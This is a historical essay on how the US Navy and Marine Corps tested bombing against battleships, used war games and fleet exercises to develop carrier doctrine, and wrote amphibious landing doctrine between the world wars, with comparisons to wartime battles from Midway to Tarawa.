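In November 1924 the Navy tested a much more modern hull, that of the battleship *Washington*. According to Cressman's *Washington (Battleship No. 47)* (2016), the ship was 75.9 per cent complete when the naval treaty of 1922 stopped work on it. The Navy set off three charges in the water to imitate the largest bombs, and two against the hull to imitate torpedoes. The ship never leaned more than five degrees, and it stayed afloat through a three-day gale with no pumps running. An aircraft also dropped a 1,440-pound armour-piercing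 shell, without explosive, from 4,000 feet, and the armoured deck stopped it. The battleship *Texas* later sank the hull with gunfire.

The Navy kept the details secret until February 1925, when its General Board, a group of senior officers, used them in a report defending the battleship. According to TIME's summary, the board argued that a bomb dropped from 12,000 feet takes 28 seconds to fall, and in that time a ship at 21 knots moves almost 1,000 feet. If the bombers flew lower, the board argued, anti-aircraft guns would hit them, and their bombs would fall too slowly to pierce a modern deck. As evidence, the board cited the guns' success in hitting cloth targets towed behind aircraft in three trials out of four. These targets could not attack the gunners, so the trials had much the same weakness as bombing an anchored ship.

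### The readings compared with the war

The board was right about level bombing, in which an aircraft drops its bombs while flying straight and horizontally. The table compares the trials with a later exercise and with the Battle of Midway in June 1942.

| Target | Conditions | Bombs | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ostfriesland*, 1921 | At anchor, from 2,000 feet or lower | 64 | 16 |
| *Virginia*, an old US battleship, 1923 | Stationary, from 3,000 feet | 14 | 1 |
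| *Iowa*, 1921 | Zigzagging slowly, from 4,000 feet | 80 | 2 |
| *Agamemnon*, a British target ship | Radio-controlled, from 5,000 to 12,000 feet | 114 | 0 |
| *Utah*, a US target ship, 1937 | Turning sharply, from 600 feet | 50 | 3 |
| Japanese ships at Midway, 1942 | Turning freely, mostly from high altitude | 322 | 0 |

*SMS Ostfriesland and Billy Mitchell*, a discussion on an aviation forum, says that the Army claimed 22 hits at Midway but Japanese records show none. Historians of the battle agree that the Army's level bombers hit nothing.

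American dive bombers sank four Japanese carriers in the same battle. A dive bomber dives at the ship and releases its bomb at perhaps 2,000 feet, so the ship has only a few seconds to turn away. This solved the problem of hitting a moving ship. But carriers were easier to sink than battleships because they had thin decks and were full of fuel and bombs. The bombs these aircraft carried seldom threatened to sink a battleship.

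Torpedoes could do that, because they opened the hull below the waterline. When Japanese aircraft attacked *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* off Malaya in December 1941, level bombers hit each ship once, without fatal damage. The bomb hit *Repulse* at the start of the attack and *Prince of Wales* near the end, after torpedoes had crippled it. Torpedo bombers hit each ship about four or five times, and both sank. The Japanese lost three aircraft. One torpedo struck *Prince of Wales* beside a turning propeller shaft. The shaft then tore open the structure around it and let water into the machinery spaces. The ship lost much of its electric power, which disabled many of its pumps and guns. The *Washington* tests could not have revealed this weakness, because the unfinished hull had no engines driving its shafts.

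Torpedo bombers did not always succeed. American carriers launched 41 of them at Midway, but they scored no hits, and fighters and guns shot down most of them. The British ships off Malaya, by contrast, had no fighters overhead until *Prince of Wales* was already sinking. The observers of 1921 were therefore right to count the absence of fighters as a serious gap in the trials. But if a battleship needed fighters to survive, it depended on carriers or nearby airfields, and it was hard to keep calling it the backbone of the fleet.

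Heavy bombs sometimes sank battleships, as Mitchell had predicted. At Pearl Harbor a level bomber destroyed the moored *Arizona* with a bomb made from a naval shell. The U.S. Navy had planned to drop similar bombs on *Ostfriesland* in 1921, but low cloud prevented it. In 1943 German aircraft sank the Italian battleship *Roma* at sea with radio-guided bombs. Unguided bombs alone never sank a battleship under way. Mitchell was right that aircraft would replace the battleship, but he was about twenty years too early and mostly wrong about how it would happen. The Joint Board described the situation in 1921 accurately but assumed it would not change.

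### What a better trial would have measured

A better trial would have tested each step of an attack separately, as the British later did with air defence at Biggin Hill. In war, airmen would have to find the ship, get past its fighters and guns, hit it while it turned, and do more damage than its crew could control. The *Ostfriesland* trial tested only the last step, and the ship had no crew aboard to control the damage.

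The Navy could have tested most of the rest with equipment it already had. It could steer *Iowa* by radio, and the ship had automatic pumps to deal with flooding. It could also have fitted fighters with cameras in place of guns to find out how many bombers they would have intercepted. In September 1922, according to HistoryCentral, 18 aircraft attacked three battleships manoeuvring at full speed and launched 17 practice torpedoes at one of them, *Arkansas*, hitting it with eight. Nobody was shooting at the aircraft, but this result against a moving ship deserved at least as much attention as the sinking of an anchored one.

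The results would have changed the estimates a great deal. At the hit rate against *Ostfriesland*, 64 bombs would score 16 hits, but at the rate against *Iowa* they would score one or two, not counting bombers that get lost or shot down. The 1937 exercise showed how hard it could be for bombers to find a ship even without an enemy. Fog hid *Utah* for much of the first day, the Navy's scouts twice reported its position wrongly, and the Army's bombers found it with 13 minutes to spare.

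The Navy would also have had to repeat the trial as aircraft improved. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it began to do so in the 1930s, first with a radio-controlled destroyer that could turn at 30 knots and from 1933 with *Utah*. Dive bombing did far better in these exercises than level bombing, which became less accurate as the aircraft flew higher to avoid the guns and as the target turned more sharply. By Pearl Harbor, the Navy's airmen had been practising against moving ships for about a decade.

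## War games, fleet exercises and the aircraft carrier

The bombing trials tested what a few aircraft could do to one ship. Meanwhile, officers at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, were working out how a fleet might use hundreds of aircraft, although the US Navy had only one small carrier until late 1927. They used war games, in which players command each side of a simulated battle or campaign and umpires rule on the results. The Navy tried some of their ideas at sea in the Fleet Problems, 21 large exercises held between 1923 and 1940.

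### How a game worked

A game began with a written problem describing the political situation, each side's forces and its task. The students split into two sides, often Blue (the United States) against Orange (Japan) or Red (Britain). Each side wrote an estimate of the situation, in which it had to consider what the enemy might do before choosing a plan. It then wrote orders for its ships. In the strategic part of a game, the sides plotted their moves on separate charts that only the umpires could compare. When the fleets met, the players moved model ships across a large gridded floor, in moves that each represented three minutes of battle. They announced courses, speeds and targets. The umpires worked out the effects from the rule book and told each side only what its commander could have known. Afterwards the class discussed the decisions.

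The Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a discussion among specialists on the games, describes a 110-page rule book from 1923 covering communications, gunfire, torpedoes, mines, submarines and aircraft. Any mistake in these rules affected the result. Norman Friedman, one of the speakers, says that William Sims, president of the Naval War College, used game results to argue that the 1922 naval treaty was a bad bargain for the United States. Sims had overstated the power of British guns, and when the figures were corrected, the American fleet did better than the British. The rules also left out lucky hits, so no ship could blow up in a game as the British battlecruiser *Hood* did in 1941.

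The games still exposed weak plans, because the students playing the enemy were trying to win. The staff also let students depart from the college's teaching. Harris Laning, who ran the tactics department in the early 1920s, recalled that some of the cleverest students told him there were better methods and that they intended to find them. Laning let them use aircraft fairly freely, within limits that aviators had set.

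### Why the first strike mattered so much

Murray considers the most important finding to be that carriers strike in separate pulses, because their aircraft arrive together, drop their bombs and return. Battleships fire at each other more or less continuously, and a fleet can shift its fire from one target to the next.

An invented example shows the difference. Blue has five ships and Red has four, all identical. In a gun battle, one ship firing steadily takes 20 minutes to sink an opponent, and each side fires at one target at a time. Blue sinks its first opponent after four minutes, and Red sinks its first after a little more than five. Blue's advantage then grows, and it has three ships left when Red's last ship sinks. If Red fires alone for the first two minutes, Blue still wins, with two ships left.

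Now suppose the ships are carriers that can each launch 40 aircraft at once, and that it takes 40 aircraft to disable one carrier and any aircraft still aboard. If Red's four carriers strike first, their 160 aircraft disable four of Blue's five. Blue's remaining carrier launches 40 aircraft and disables one Red carrier. Red's next strike disables that last Blue carrier, so the smaller fleet wins with three carriers left.

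| Battle | Blue ships left, of 5 | Red ships left, of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Guns, both sides open fire together | 3 | 0 |
| Guns, Red fires alone for two minutes | 2 | 0 |
| Carriers, both strikes arrive together | 1 | 0 |
| Carriers, Blue strikes first | 5 | 0 |
| Carriers, Red strikes first | 0 | 3 |
| Carriers, Red strikes first but launches only 10 aircraft per ship | 4 | 0 |

The last row shows why surprise was not enough. With only 10 aircraft from each ship, Red's first strike disables one opposing carrier, and the other four send back enough aircraft to disable all of Red's carriers. The example leaves out defending fighters and aircraft that get lost, both of which mattered greatly in practice. But it shows why the Navy came to want as many aircraft as possible on each carrier, quick ways to launch them, and enough range to strike first.

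In a game at the end of 1923, Blue had five carriers and Red had four, more than any navy then possessed. Blue sent 200 aircraft against the Red fleet and damaged its carriers and one battleship. Murray says the game pointed to the need for concentrated strikes and an organized air defence, and suggested that the enemy's carriers should be the first target.

### Reeves and the *Langley*

Joseph Reeves took the college's senior course in 1923, then headed the tactics department and supervised the games of 1924–25. In 1925 he took charge of the aircraft on *Langley*, the Navy's first carrier, a converted coal ship that could operate 14 aircraft at the time.

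Lowering each aircraft to the hangar after it landed kept the next pilot waiting. Reeves's crews learned to push the aircraft forward to the bow instead and raise a wire barrier behind it, so that a pilot who missed the arresting wires would not crash into the parked aircraft. Once everyone had landed, they moved the aircraft back to the stern for the next launch. They also refuelled and rearmed faster. Murray says that within a year *Langley* could launch 48 aircraft. *The Interwar Navy's Lessons in Preparing for Great Power Conflict* (Russell, 2021) gives the ship's maximum as 36, so the higher figure probably depended on crowding the deck.

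The barrier was reliable only if aircraft landed slowly, so fleet commanders insisted on a landing speed of 65 miles an hour. In 1937 an officer in the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics complained that this limit was preventing the development of more powerful fighters.

Murray claims that the college created carrier doctrine before the Navy had an operational carrier. The Navy commissioned *Langley* in March 1922, well before the game with five carriers against four, so the claim depends on what "operational" means. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation* treats the ship as an experiment at first, and Russell notes that it was still on trials during Fleet Problem I in early 1923. It did not join the battle fleet until late 1924. Murray is right about the order of events, but "doctrine" is too strong a word. The games produced a sound idea about striking power and targets. Reeves's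 crews worked out how to handle the aircraft at sea, and in 1943 the Navy was still learning how to defend carriers and operate several together. The Americans could also draw on British experience from the First World War.

### How results reached the fleet and came back

Because *Langley* was not ready for Fleet Problem I, two battleships stood in for carriers. Each had one seaplane representing a squadron of 15. The seaplane from *Oklahoma* "destroyed" the locks at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal before the Army's defending aircraft responded. Some senior officers blamed the result on the artificial rules and the Army's lack of preparation, but the exercise still led to calls for real carriers and for escorts that could keep up with the fleet.

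Ideas from Newport helped shape later exercises, and instructors from the college often served as umpires. After each exercise, the commanders explained their decisions at a large meeting. Russell says 800 officers attended the 1925 meeting. The umpires then took the results back to the college, where they influenced the next year's games.

The games also influenced shipbuilding. Laning told the General Board, which advised on ship design, how carriers had performed in the games. According to Friedman, a later president of the college answered a question about carriers with percentages from the 1930 games. The college lost much of this influence after 1933, though Friedman argues that the Navy had already made most of the decisions that shaped its wartime fleet.

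### Mock attacks on Panama and Pearl Harbor

*Lexington* and *Saratoga*, large, fast carriers that the Navy had converted from battlecruisers, first took part in a Fleet Problem in January 1929. In that exercise, Fleet Problem IX, *Saratoga* and one cruiser left the attacking fleet and made a high-speed run through the night. Before dawn, *Saratoga* launched about 70 aircraft against the Panama Canal, surprising the defenders. William Pratt, who commanded the attacking side and had been president of the Naval War College, told the meeting afterwards that the Navy would come to accept Reeves's plan for a powerful, mobile force, "the nucleus of which is the carrier".

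On Sunday 7 February 1932, carrier aircraft made a mock dawn attack on Pearl Harbor. Their commander was Harry Yarnell, one of the early planners for a war with Japan. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) assigns the raid to Fleet Problem XIII and mentions only the carrier *Lexington*. Other accounts place it in a joint Army and Navy exercise just before that Fleet Problem, with *Saratoga* also taking part.

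According to Jones, the official reports on both exercises were cautious and focused on operational shortcomings, partly because of a belief that battleships would decide the war. Even in 1939, Ernest King, a senior officer and pilot, warned against using carriers for sustained strikes. Jones does not portray these officers as foolish, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Learning War* (2018) says that historians long ago rejected the idea that battleship officers held naval aviation back.

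Some of the caution about carriers was sensible. Later on the day of the Panama raid, the umpires ruled that the defenders had sunk *Saratoga* three times. Nobody yet had a good way to protect a carrier, since there was no radar and fighters were hardly faster than the bombers they had to catch. In 1936 Reeves, by then commander of the US Fleet, wrote in capital letters that the fleet must have "airplanes that can fight other airplanes". It was reasonable to conclude from the exercises that a carrier might attack a base once and then be lost. But a single attack could badly damage a base even if the carrier was lost afterwards, and the Army and Navy did much less about that danger at Pearl Harbor.

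### The British and Japanese carriers

Britain invented the aircraft carrier but had lost its lead by 1939. The Royal Air Force took over the navy's aircraft in 1918, and the Admiralty did not regain full control until 1939. According to Russell, the Admiralty and the Air Ministry had to agree on every step, while the RAF, which knew little about flying from ships, designed and bought the aircraft. The navy also had few experienced pilots senior enough to argue for aircraft.

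British officers seem to have done less war gaming, though Friedman admits that comparisons are difficult. He describes two large models at the British tactical school, one showing the Battle of Jutland in 1916 as it happened and the other with modern improvements. Friedman objects that with modern aircraft there would have been no such battle. *Agents of Innovation* (Pearlman, 2010), a review of a book on the General Board, describes the British and Japanese navies as hierarchical and divided into factions, while the American board listened to officers of almost any rank.

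British carriers also held fewer aircraft because the navy expected to fight in the North Sea and the Mediterranean, within range of land-based bombers, and so built carriers with armoured hangars from 1936. The first, *Illustrious*, was designed for 36 aircraft, while the American *Yorktown* could carry 80 or more. In November 1940, 21 biplanes from *Illustrious* put three Italian battleships out of action in harbour at Taranto. The British also learned to direct fighters by radar from their ships. American observers reported on the method, and William Halsey tried it on *Yorktown* in the summer of 1941.

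The Japanese navy was the first to fully adopt the massed strike. In April 1941 it put its main carriers under one command, and that December six of them sent about 350 aircraft to attack Pearl Harbor in two waves. American carriers still mostly operated one at a time. *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996) concludes that the British, American and Japanese navies all underestimated how much aircraft would change naval war, the British most and the Japanese least. That seems fair for 1941, though the Japanese admirals, too, still expected battleships to fight the decisive battle.

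### Japan's games before Midway

Japanese officers had learned war gaming from the Germans in the nineteenth century and credited it with some of their success against Russia in 1904–05. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* says that between the world wars they increasingly used games to support plans their leaders already favoured. According to Friedman, Japanese players rehearsed their own operation and then looked for what might go wrong, whereas in American games at Newport the opposing side was free to wreck the plan.

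In May 1942 the Japanese staff rehearsed the attack on Midway aboard the battleship *Yamato*. Two naval officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, described the game in a book after the war. During the game, American bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers, and an umpire used dice to rule that they had scored nine hits and sunk *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Matome Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff and director of the game, cut the hits to three, so that *Kaga* sank and *Akagi* was only damaged. *Kaga* then reappeared in the next stage.

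Ugaki had some reason to reject nine hits, given how badly level bombers did in the real battle. But three hits still meant that American aircraft could reach the carriers, and the staff should have considered what dive bombers from an American carrier might do. CIMSEC notes that games had led planners to change parts of the Pearl Harbor operation, but did not get their leaders to look more closely at a critical part of the Midway plan. Bringing *Kaga* back is harder to excuse, because it let the players plan the next operation as if they had lost nothing in the attack.

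The Battle of Midway in June 1942 went much like the invented example in which the smaller fleet strikes first. The Americans had three carriers and the Japanese four. American dive bombers disabled three Japanese carriers within minutes. The fourth, *Hiryu*, launched its remaining aircraft and crippled *Yorktown*, and the Americans destroyed *Hiryu* that afternoon. The American squadrons had lost touch with one another and did not deliver the massed strike that the games recommended. Two groups of dive bombers reached the Japanese fleet at almost the same time partly by luck.

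### Nimitz's claim that almost nothing was a surprise

Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet from the end of 1941, had studied at Newport in 1922–23. In his 1923 thesis he wrote that the American fleet would have to cross the Pacific with an enormous train of supply ships, and either refuel at sea or seize bases on the way; in the war it did both. Murray adds that games had pointed to the importance of resupply at sea as early as 1921, although the Navy lacked the money to develop it for most of the period.

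In *An Address to Naval War College*, Nimitz (1960) said that students had fought the war with Japan in the game rooms in so many ways that nothing in the actual war surprised him, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics", in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships. Sea History (2020) observes that he was playing to his audience. Jon Scott Logel, a professor at the college, told the Hoover Institution that Nimitz and the college agreed on the familiar wording of the remark by letter in 1962.

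The remark is not literally true. The range of Japanese torpedoes surprised the Americans, as did the faults in their own. Officers who had seen night attacks in games might not have been surprised by the night battles off Guadalcanal in 1942, but the fleet was still unprepared for them. Powers, a US Navy lieutenant writing in 2014, points out that the college's games had shown how effective night attacks could be, and that naval intelligence had reported on Japan's training for them. But the fleet had practised night fighting as a prelude to a great battle between battleships, not as sudden fights at close range between small groups of ships. On 30 November, off Tassafaronga, a weaker force of Japanese destroyers sank one American cruiser and damaged three, even though the American force had an almost perfect radar picture.

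Nimitz made a more modest claim on 2 December 1941, five days before Pearl Harbor, when he told that year's graduates that the college had trained them to reason through difficult problems and to act separately in support of a common plan. Logel likewise argues, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, that the games formed "habits of mind" and did not predict the war. This version is more believable, partly because Nimitz said it before he knew how the war would end. Raymond Spruance's career also fits it, since he had taught at Newport and commanded carriers successfully at Midway although he was not a pilot.

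### What the carrier forces learned in the war

Jones credits the carriers' success mostly to learning between 1942 and 1944. In the battles around Guadalcanal, American carriers operated singly or in loose pairs, with improvised communications, unreliable direction of fighters and conflicting launch times. By the end of October 1942 the Navy had lost *Lexington*, *Yorktown*, *Wasp* and *Hornet*. The captain of the badly damaged *Enterprise* wrote that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine".

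Change came slowly at first. King's staff did not issue its bulletins on the autumn battles until March 1943, and Jones says there was still no firm guidance that spring on how to arrange several carriers. Individual admirals did much of the early work. Frederick Sherman drafted principles for keeping carriers in one tight formation and coordinating their launches. In mid-1943 the Pacific Fleet issued a common doctrine, PAC-10, which let commanders move carriers from one group to another without retraining them. Better radios and radar displays, and a room on each ship where officers combined the reports, let officers direct fighters against several attacks at once.

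In 1923 a carrier fleet had seemed able to attack only in pulses, not in a steady stream, but the new methods changed this too. By early 1944 the fast carrier force had many more carriers, and fighters that could protect them. It was sending aircraft against Japanese bases continuously, giving the defenders no rest between attacks. Carriers could now keep up a stream of fire, at least against an island, which could not move away.

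Jones is convincing about formations, air defence and the control of fighters. The prewar Navy could not have worked these out fully, because it had few carriers and received its first shipboard radars only shortly before the war. But the fleet of 1944 still relied on large air groups parked on deck, dive bombers and officers who understood aircraft, all of which the Navy had developed before 1941. Creating them after Pearl Harbor would have taken years. In its review of the historian Trent Hone's book *Learning War*, the Australian Naval Institute goes further and traces the wartime doctrine to the Navy's peacetime habit of experiment. Jones's account of officers circulating criticisms and proposals gives this view some support.

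The Japanese navy had the same battles to learn from, and began the war with better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots. Jones blames its decline on rigid doctrine and a training system too narrow to replace lost pilots. Combat experience alone was not enough. But Japan also lacked the shipyards and fuel to rebuild its carrier force as the Americans did, so it would probably have lost even if its officers had learned as fast.

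## Writing doctrine for landings under fire

The island advance in War Plan Orange depended on troops who could land from boats on a defended beach. In 1920 many officers doubted that anyone could do this against modern weapons.

### What officers concluded from Gallipoli

In April 1915 British, French, Australian and New Zealand troops landed on the Gallipoli peninsula to open the sea route to Constantinople and force the Ottoman Empire out of the First World War. They never got more than a few miles inland, and the last of them left in January 1916. Roger Keyes, who had been chief of staff to the naval squadron there, later wrote that storming a defended beach in daylight was folly. *Getting the Shells to Fall Where You Want Them* (Hemler, 2020) describes similar doubts in the US Army, where Major General William Haan pointed out in 1920 that men landing from boats would have little ammunition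 and only the smallest guns.

Mistakes explain much of the failure. Hemler notes that some units landed on the wrong beaches, in places their maps did not show, and that commanders hesitated once ashore. At one beach about 2,000 men landed unopposed, waited for orders and returned to their ships the next day. The British admiral L. E. H. Maund, quoted in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Progress and Purpose*, thought the campaign had lacked technique, equipment and belief, "shortcomings that could all be overcome". The American Marine colonel Robert Dunlap made a similar case in 1921. The argument was reasonable, but identifying the errors could not prove that a landing without them would have succeeded.

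### Why the Marines took up the problem

The US Marine Corps, part of the Navy Department, guarded ships and naval stations and fought small wars in the Caribbean. Before 1914 it had also trained to defend overseas bases. In January 1920 the Navy's senior officer, Admiral Robert Coontz, ordered the Corps to prepare a force of 8,000 men who could sail within 48 hours to seize bases in the Marshall and Caroline Islands.

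The Marine Corps also had to justify its existence. *Marines with Marine Training* (Soneson, 2024) describes a hearing in early 1921 at which Congressman Patrick Kelley questioned the Corps' commandant, John Lejeune, about the force he kept ready at Quantico, Virginia. Kelley said that abolishing the force would save $10 million and that the Army could do its work. The Marines therefore had an interest in finding that landings were possible, but they also had good reason to get the details right, because they would be the ones making the landings.

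### Earl Ellis's study of Micronesia

In 1921 Major Earl Ellis, a staff officer who had served under Lejeune in France, wrote a plan for taking Japan's islands in the central Pacific. Soneson corrects later accounts of Ellis as a lone visionary by noting that Coontz's order came before the plan, and that in 1911 Henry Davis, a Marine officer, had already urged training in seizing bases.

Ellis's chapter on the attack, *The Reduction of the Islands*, describes the landing in detail. Ellis wanted transports to approach in the dark and land their troops at daybreak, to give them a full day ashore. Each transport should carry a complete fighting unit. Warships should fire from the sides so that they could continue until the boats were close to the beach. On a small coral island, he wrote, the landing would "entirely succeed or fail practically on the beach". He also expected Japan to start the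 war, and saw that it did not need to fortify the islands beforehand because it would have time once the war began.

Ellis was much less accurate about the size and shape of the campaign. The table compares his plan for the Marshalls with the American attack in 1944. He had allowed 2,000 men for each regiment.

| Atoll | Ellis's plan, 1921 | What happened in 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Eniwetok | 4,000 men, to win a fleet base | About 10,000 men took it |
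| Wotje | 4,000 men | The Americans bypassed it |
| Jaluit | 2,000 men | The Americans bypassed it |
| Kwajalein | Part of a group for one regiment of 2,000 | More than 40,000 men took it |
| Majuro | Part of another group for one regiment | A small force took it unopposed |

Ellis thought 18,000 men, including a reserve, could take all the Marshalls. He wanted to attack the main atolls at the same time, so that Japan could not concentrate against the American fleet. In 1944 the Americans took a few atolls and cut off the rest. According to the Marine Corps' foreword to the 1992 reprint of Ellis's *Advanced Base Operations in Micronesia*, the real campaign differed from the plan only where technology had advanced. Carrier aircraft explain why the Americans could safely bypass Wotje and Jaluit, but not why Kwajalein needed so many more men than Ellis expected.

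The foreword acknowledges more openly that Ellis was also wrong to expect the Americans to use gas and to credit them with a racial superiority in hand weapons and staying power. He died in the Palau Islands in May 1923, probably from heavy drinking, while travelling as a trader to inspect Japanese territory.

### The manual of 1934

The Marines had few chances to practise in the 1920s. *Evolution of Modern Amphibious Warfare, 1920-1941*, a chapter of the Corps' official history, says a landing on the Caribbean island of Culebra in 1924 was most notable for its mistakes, including unsuitable boats, a superficial bombardment and badly stowed supplies. In an exercise in Hawaii the next year, 1,500 Marines represented a force of 42,000. Commitments in Nicaragua and China then stopped the exercises, although in 1927 the Joint Board formally gave the Corps the task of seizing bases for the fleet.

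Gallipoli became a main subject at the Marine Corps Schools in Quantico. Murray reports that the share of the curriculum on landing operations rose from 25 per cent in the mid-1920s to 60 per cent in the 1930s. In December 1933 the Navy created the Fleet Marine Force, a permanent body of Marines that would serve under the fleet's commander when at sea or on exercises. It was meant to stop other duties from constantly breaking up the landing force, but it had only about 3,000 men in August 1934.

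In November 1933 the schools suspended all classes and had teachers and students write a manual. The *Tentative Manual for Landing Operations*, issued two months later, treated a landing as an attack on a defensive position, with ships' guns and aircraft replacing field artillery until the troops could bring artillery ashore.

The manual put a senior naval officer in command of the whole operation. The commander of the troops ranked alongside the heads of the transport, gunfire and air groups. This made sense while the troops were in boats, since only the ships could respond to an enemy. But the manual did not specify when the troops' commander should become free to run the battle ashore. According to the official history, the manual's writers did not foresee this problem.

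Naval gunfire was the hardest subject to write doctrine for. Ships' guns fire on a flat path, so a small error could drop shells among the landing troops. Armour-piercing shells buried themselves in sand before they exploded. Ships carried few of the more suitable bombardment shells because they had to be ready to fight other ships.

Major Charles Barrett, who had served on a Marine board that studied gunfire in 1931, explained the problem of timing in a letter to a naval officer. Boats moving at eight knots would take about five and a half minutes to cover the last 1,500 yards to the beach. If the defenders' machine guns opened fire at that distance, Barrett thought the ships would have only two or three minutes to respond, because they had to stop firing before the boats arrived. An alert enemy would probably hold fire until the men were climbing out of the boats, when the ships could not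 help. Once ashore, troops who stopped to call for gunfire would lose momentum.

Barrett could not solve this problem and accepted a fixed timetable. The manual also used one, and conceded that the gap between the end of the bombardment and the first landing would be "inherently large". Hemler counts 28 pages in the manual on the naval support groups and less than one on coordinating their fire.

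The manual called for three times as many aircraft as the enemy had, and the Navy later raised this to four times. Pilots would guide the boats, lay smoke, observe the ships' fire and attack the defenders. Marine pilots had supported troops closely in Nicaragua, where they could slow their engines and listen for machine-gun fire. By 1940 their aircraft were too fast for this. A report on that year's exercise said the airmen had at one stage been "impartial in their attack", because they had trouble telling friendly hills from enemy ones.

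The rules for getting from ship to shore worked better. Each transport carrying combat troops was to bring enough boats to land a reinforced battalion, so that losing one ship would not cripple the landing. Control vessels were to lead the boats to a marked line, and from there the boats would go ashore in waves. Each boat would carry a board with a letter and number showing its place. Marines used much the same system in their first landing of the war, at Guadalcanal in August 1942.

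The manual also changed how the Marines loaded ships. A commercial loader fills every cubic foot, but this can bury ammunition under tents. The Marines instead loaded supplies so that they came off in the order the troops would need them, even if this wasted space. On each ship, one officer measured the holds and planned where everything would go.

A beach party under a naval officer controlled and unloaded the boats, and the landing force's shore party moved the supplies inland. Neither party had authority over the other. In practice the labourers came from units in reserve, which left the commander without a reserve while they worked.

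The Navy adopted a revised version as *Landing Operations Doctrine* (1938) and ordered all copies of the 1935 edition burned. The Army based its own manual, the War Department's *Landing Operations on Hostile Shores* (1941), largely on the Navy's.

### What the exercises could and could not reveal

From 1935 to 1941 the Navy and Marines held a Fleet Landing Exercise each winter, in the Caribbean or off California. In the summer of 1941 they held a larger exercise at New River, North Carolina.

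Only the larger exercises exposed the weakness in supply. Early ones landed little more than rations and small amounts of ammunition and fuel. A Marine officer recalled that the shore party for a brigade in January 1941 had been "one elderly major and two small piles of ammunition boxes". At New River the troops could land only three days' worth of most supplies. Major General Holland Smith, who commanded the landing force, asked for a single shore party and for troops whose main job was unloading. The Marines added a battalion of about 700 men for this purpose in January 1942. The Navy adopted the single shore party on 1 August, six days before the Guadalcanal landing, where inexperience in handling supplies nearly had serious consequences.

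Gunfire and air support improved much less because the exercises hardly tested how they would work together. Umpires marked enemy units with flags and often made ships fire at a different beach or island from the one where the troops were landing. This kept the men safe, but nobody had to stop a barrage at the right moment or move it when the troops advanced. One airman wrote that, apart from "a vigorous exercise of the imagination", his squadron had learned almost nothing from an exercise in California. Several observers asked for more realistic training. A 1938 report suggested making troops request naval gunfire during the exercise, which would at least have tested communications safely.

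### Boats that could land on a beach

The exercises were a much better test of landing craft, because a bad boat would fail in the surf even without enemy fire. Five standard Navy boats sank in four-foot surf at San Clemente, off California, in 1937. A Marine quoted in *Marines in World War II Commemorative Series* remembered jumping out of such boats about 50 yards from the beach: "Sometimes your hat floated and sometimes you made it."

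*Development of Landing Craft*, the official history's next chapter, describes the search for better landing craft. The Navy planned to carry Marines on battleships and cruisers, whose boat hoists could lift only five tons, so it wanted boats no more than 30 feet long. It tried modified fishing boats, but men had to drop ten feet from the bow to the sand. The Navy's Bureau of Construction and Repair then began designing its own boats.

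Andrew Higgins, a New Orleans boatbuilder, already had a promising boat, the Eureka, which he had designed in 1926 for trappers and oil drillers working in shallow water. Its bow could run up a bank, and a tunnel under the stern protected the propeller. Higgins declined to bid for the Navy's trials in 1936, and when he offered the boat later that year, the Navy had no money left for experiments. He eventually built one for the Navy at a loss.

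Marines preferred the Higgins boat in the exercises of 1939 and 1940, but the bureau's representative thought it too heavy and slow. The Navy split its first order for 64 boats equally between the two designs. In September 1940 it chose a 36-foot Higgins boat, partly because new transports could lift the larger size. Men still had to climb over its sides. In April 1941 a Marine officer showed Higgins a picture of a Japanese landing craft with a bow ramp, and by 21 May Higgins had a working version on Lake Pontchartrain.

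The bureau made a more serious mistake with boats for tanks. In the spring of 1942 it ordered 1,100 boats of its own design for the invasion of North Africa before comparing that design with Higgins's. In a trial near Norfolk, Virginia, in waves no higher than two feet, the bureau's boat took on water and nearly overturned under a 30-ton tank. Higgins's boat landed its tank without difficulty, and the bureau told all the yards to build that one instead.

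The tracked landing vehicle, or LVT, began as a rescue vehicle that Donald Roebling, a wealthy inventor in Florida, built in 1935 for use in the Everglades. Flanges on its tracks pushed it through water, and it could also drive on land. An admiral saw a picture of it in *Life* magazine in 1937 and showed the picture to a Marine general. The Marines asked for a trial model in 1938, but the Navy refused to save money. The first production vehicle appeared in July 1941. The Marines wanted it mainly to carry supplies, though they were also planning an armed version.

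### Japanese and British preparation

Japan had better equipment earlier. Its army had ramped landing craft by the early 1930s and, by the middle of the decade, a ship that could launch loaded craft through doors in its stern. The army used both in China from 1937. Its troops preferred to land at night where there were few defenders, and in 1941 and 1942 this worked well in Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. This approach was less suited to a small island where the defenders could cover every beach. At Wake Island in December 1941, American shore guns drove off the first Japanese attempt.

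Britain kept revising its manual on combined operations, so Murray seems too harsh in saying that British military schools studied Gallipoli only to prove that such operations were impossible. But Britain did not set up a permanent centre to develop landing craft and methods until 1938, and most of its plans assumed that its troops would land at friendly French ports. In August 1942, about 6,000 men raided the defended port of Dieppe without battleships or a heavy preliminary bombardment. More than half of those who landed were killed, wounded or captured.

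### The test at Tarawa

On 20 November 1943 the 2nd Marine Division attacked Betio, a small island in Tarawa Atoll in the Gilberts. Nearly 5,000 men defended the island, and a coral reef surrounded it. The attack was the first test of the American doctrine against a heavily fortified atoll.

The Navy planned a bombardment of only about three hours to preserve surprise, and its planners hoped that heavy shelling of the whole island would be enough. The ships ceased fire at 8:55, while the first LVTs were still on their way in, and the Marines began landing about 15 minutes later. Barrett had worried about this gap, and the manual had allowed it. Two destroyers had fired on the eastern landing beach from close range inside the lagoon. They also stopped at 8:55, but the U.S. Marine Corps' *The Singapore Guns* suggests that their fire kept the defenders under cover for some time afterwards. The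 first three waves there lost only 25 men.

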